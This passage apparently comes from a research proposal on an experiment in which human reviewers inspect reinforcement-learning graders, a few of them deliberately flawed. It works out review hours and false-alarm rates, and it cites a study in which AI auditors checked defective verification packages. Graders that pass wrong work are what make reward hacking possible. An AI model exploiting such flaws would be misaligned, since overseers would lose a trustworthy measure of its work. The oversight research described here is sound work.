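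Reviewers would spend most of their time on sound graders. At 20 minutes per grader, 40 reviewers would need more than 1,300 hours in total to inspect 4,000 graders, of which only 80 would be flawed. Including a higher proportion of flawed graders would reduce the hours needed, but the experiment would then measure the attention of people who expect to find flaws. As a compromise, a second, smaller group could review sets in which 20 of 100 graders are flawed. If the two groups recognized flaws at similar rates, later experiments could use the shorter design.

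The experiment would also measure the false-alarm rate on the sound graders. If reviewers recognized 30% of the flaws and wrongly reported 5% of the sound graders, they would produce 24 correct reports and 196 false ones. A team might not follow up on reports that are right only 11% of the time, so the experiment should include the follow-up and count a flaw as caught only if the people checking the report accept the report.

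*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) offers a small example of how to build test materials. For each of 12 programming tasks, the study created a sound package and a defective one. Every defective package still passed its formal check, so an auditor had to notice that the check was proving the wrong thing. In nine of the pairs, covering three kinds of defect, AI auditors caught eight defects at first and all nine after retries, and they accepted all nine sound versions. A human expert also reviewed the pairs, at about five minutes each, but knew which packages were defective. The expert's review therefore served only to confirm the materials, and the study measured only the AI auditors' performance.

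Finally, the experiment could test the advantages that might make existing rates too pessimistic. Reviewers would first give a verdict after reading the grader and prompt. They would then get a way to run solutions, followed by the previous version of the grader and a few rollouts. After each addition, they would give a new verdict. These verdicts would show which kind of help exposes flaws that the others miss. A comparison group would need the same extra time with nothing new to look at, because some reviewers would find the flaw by reading the grader again.
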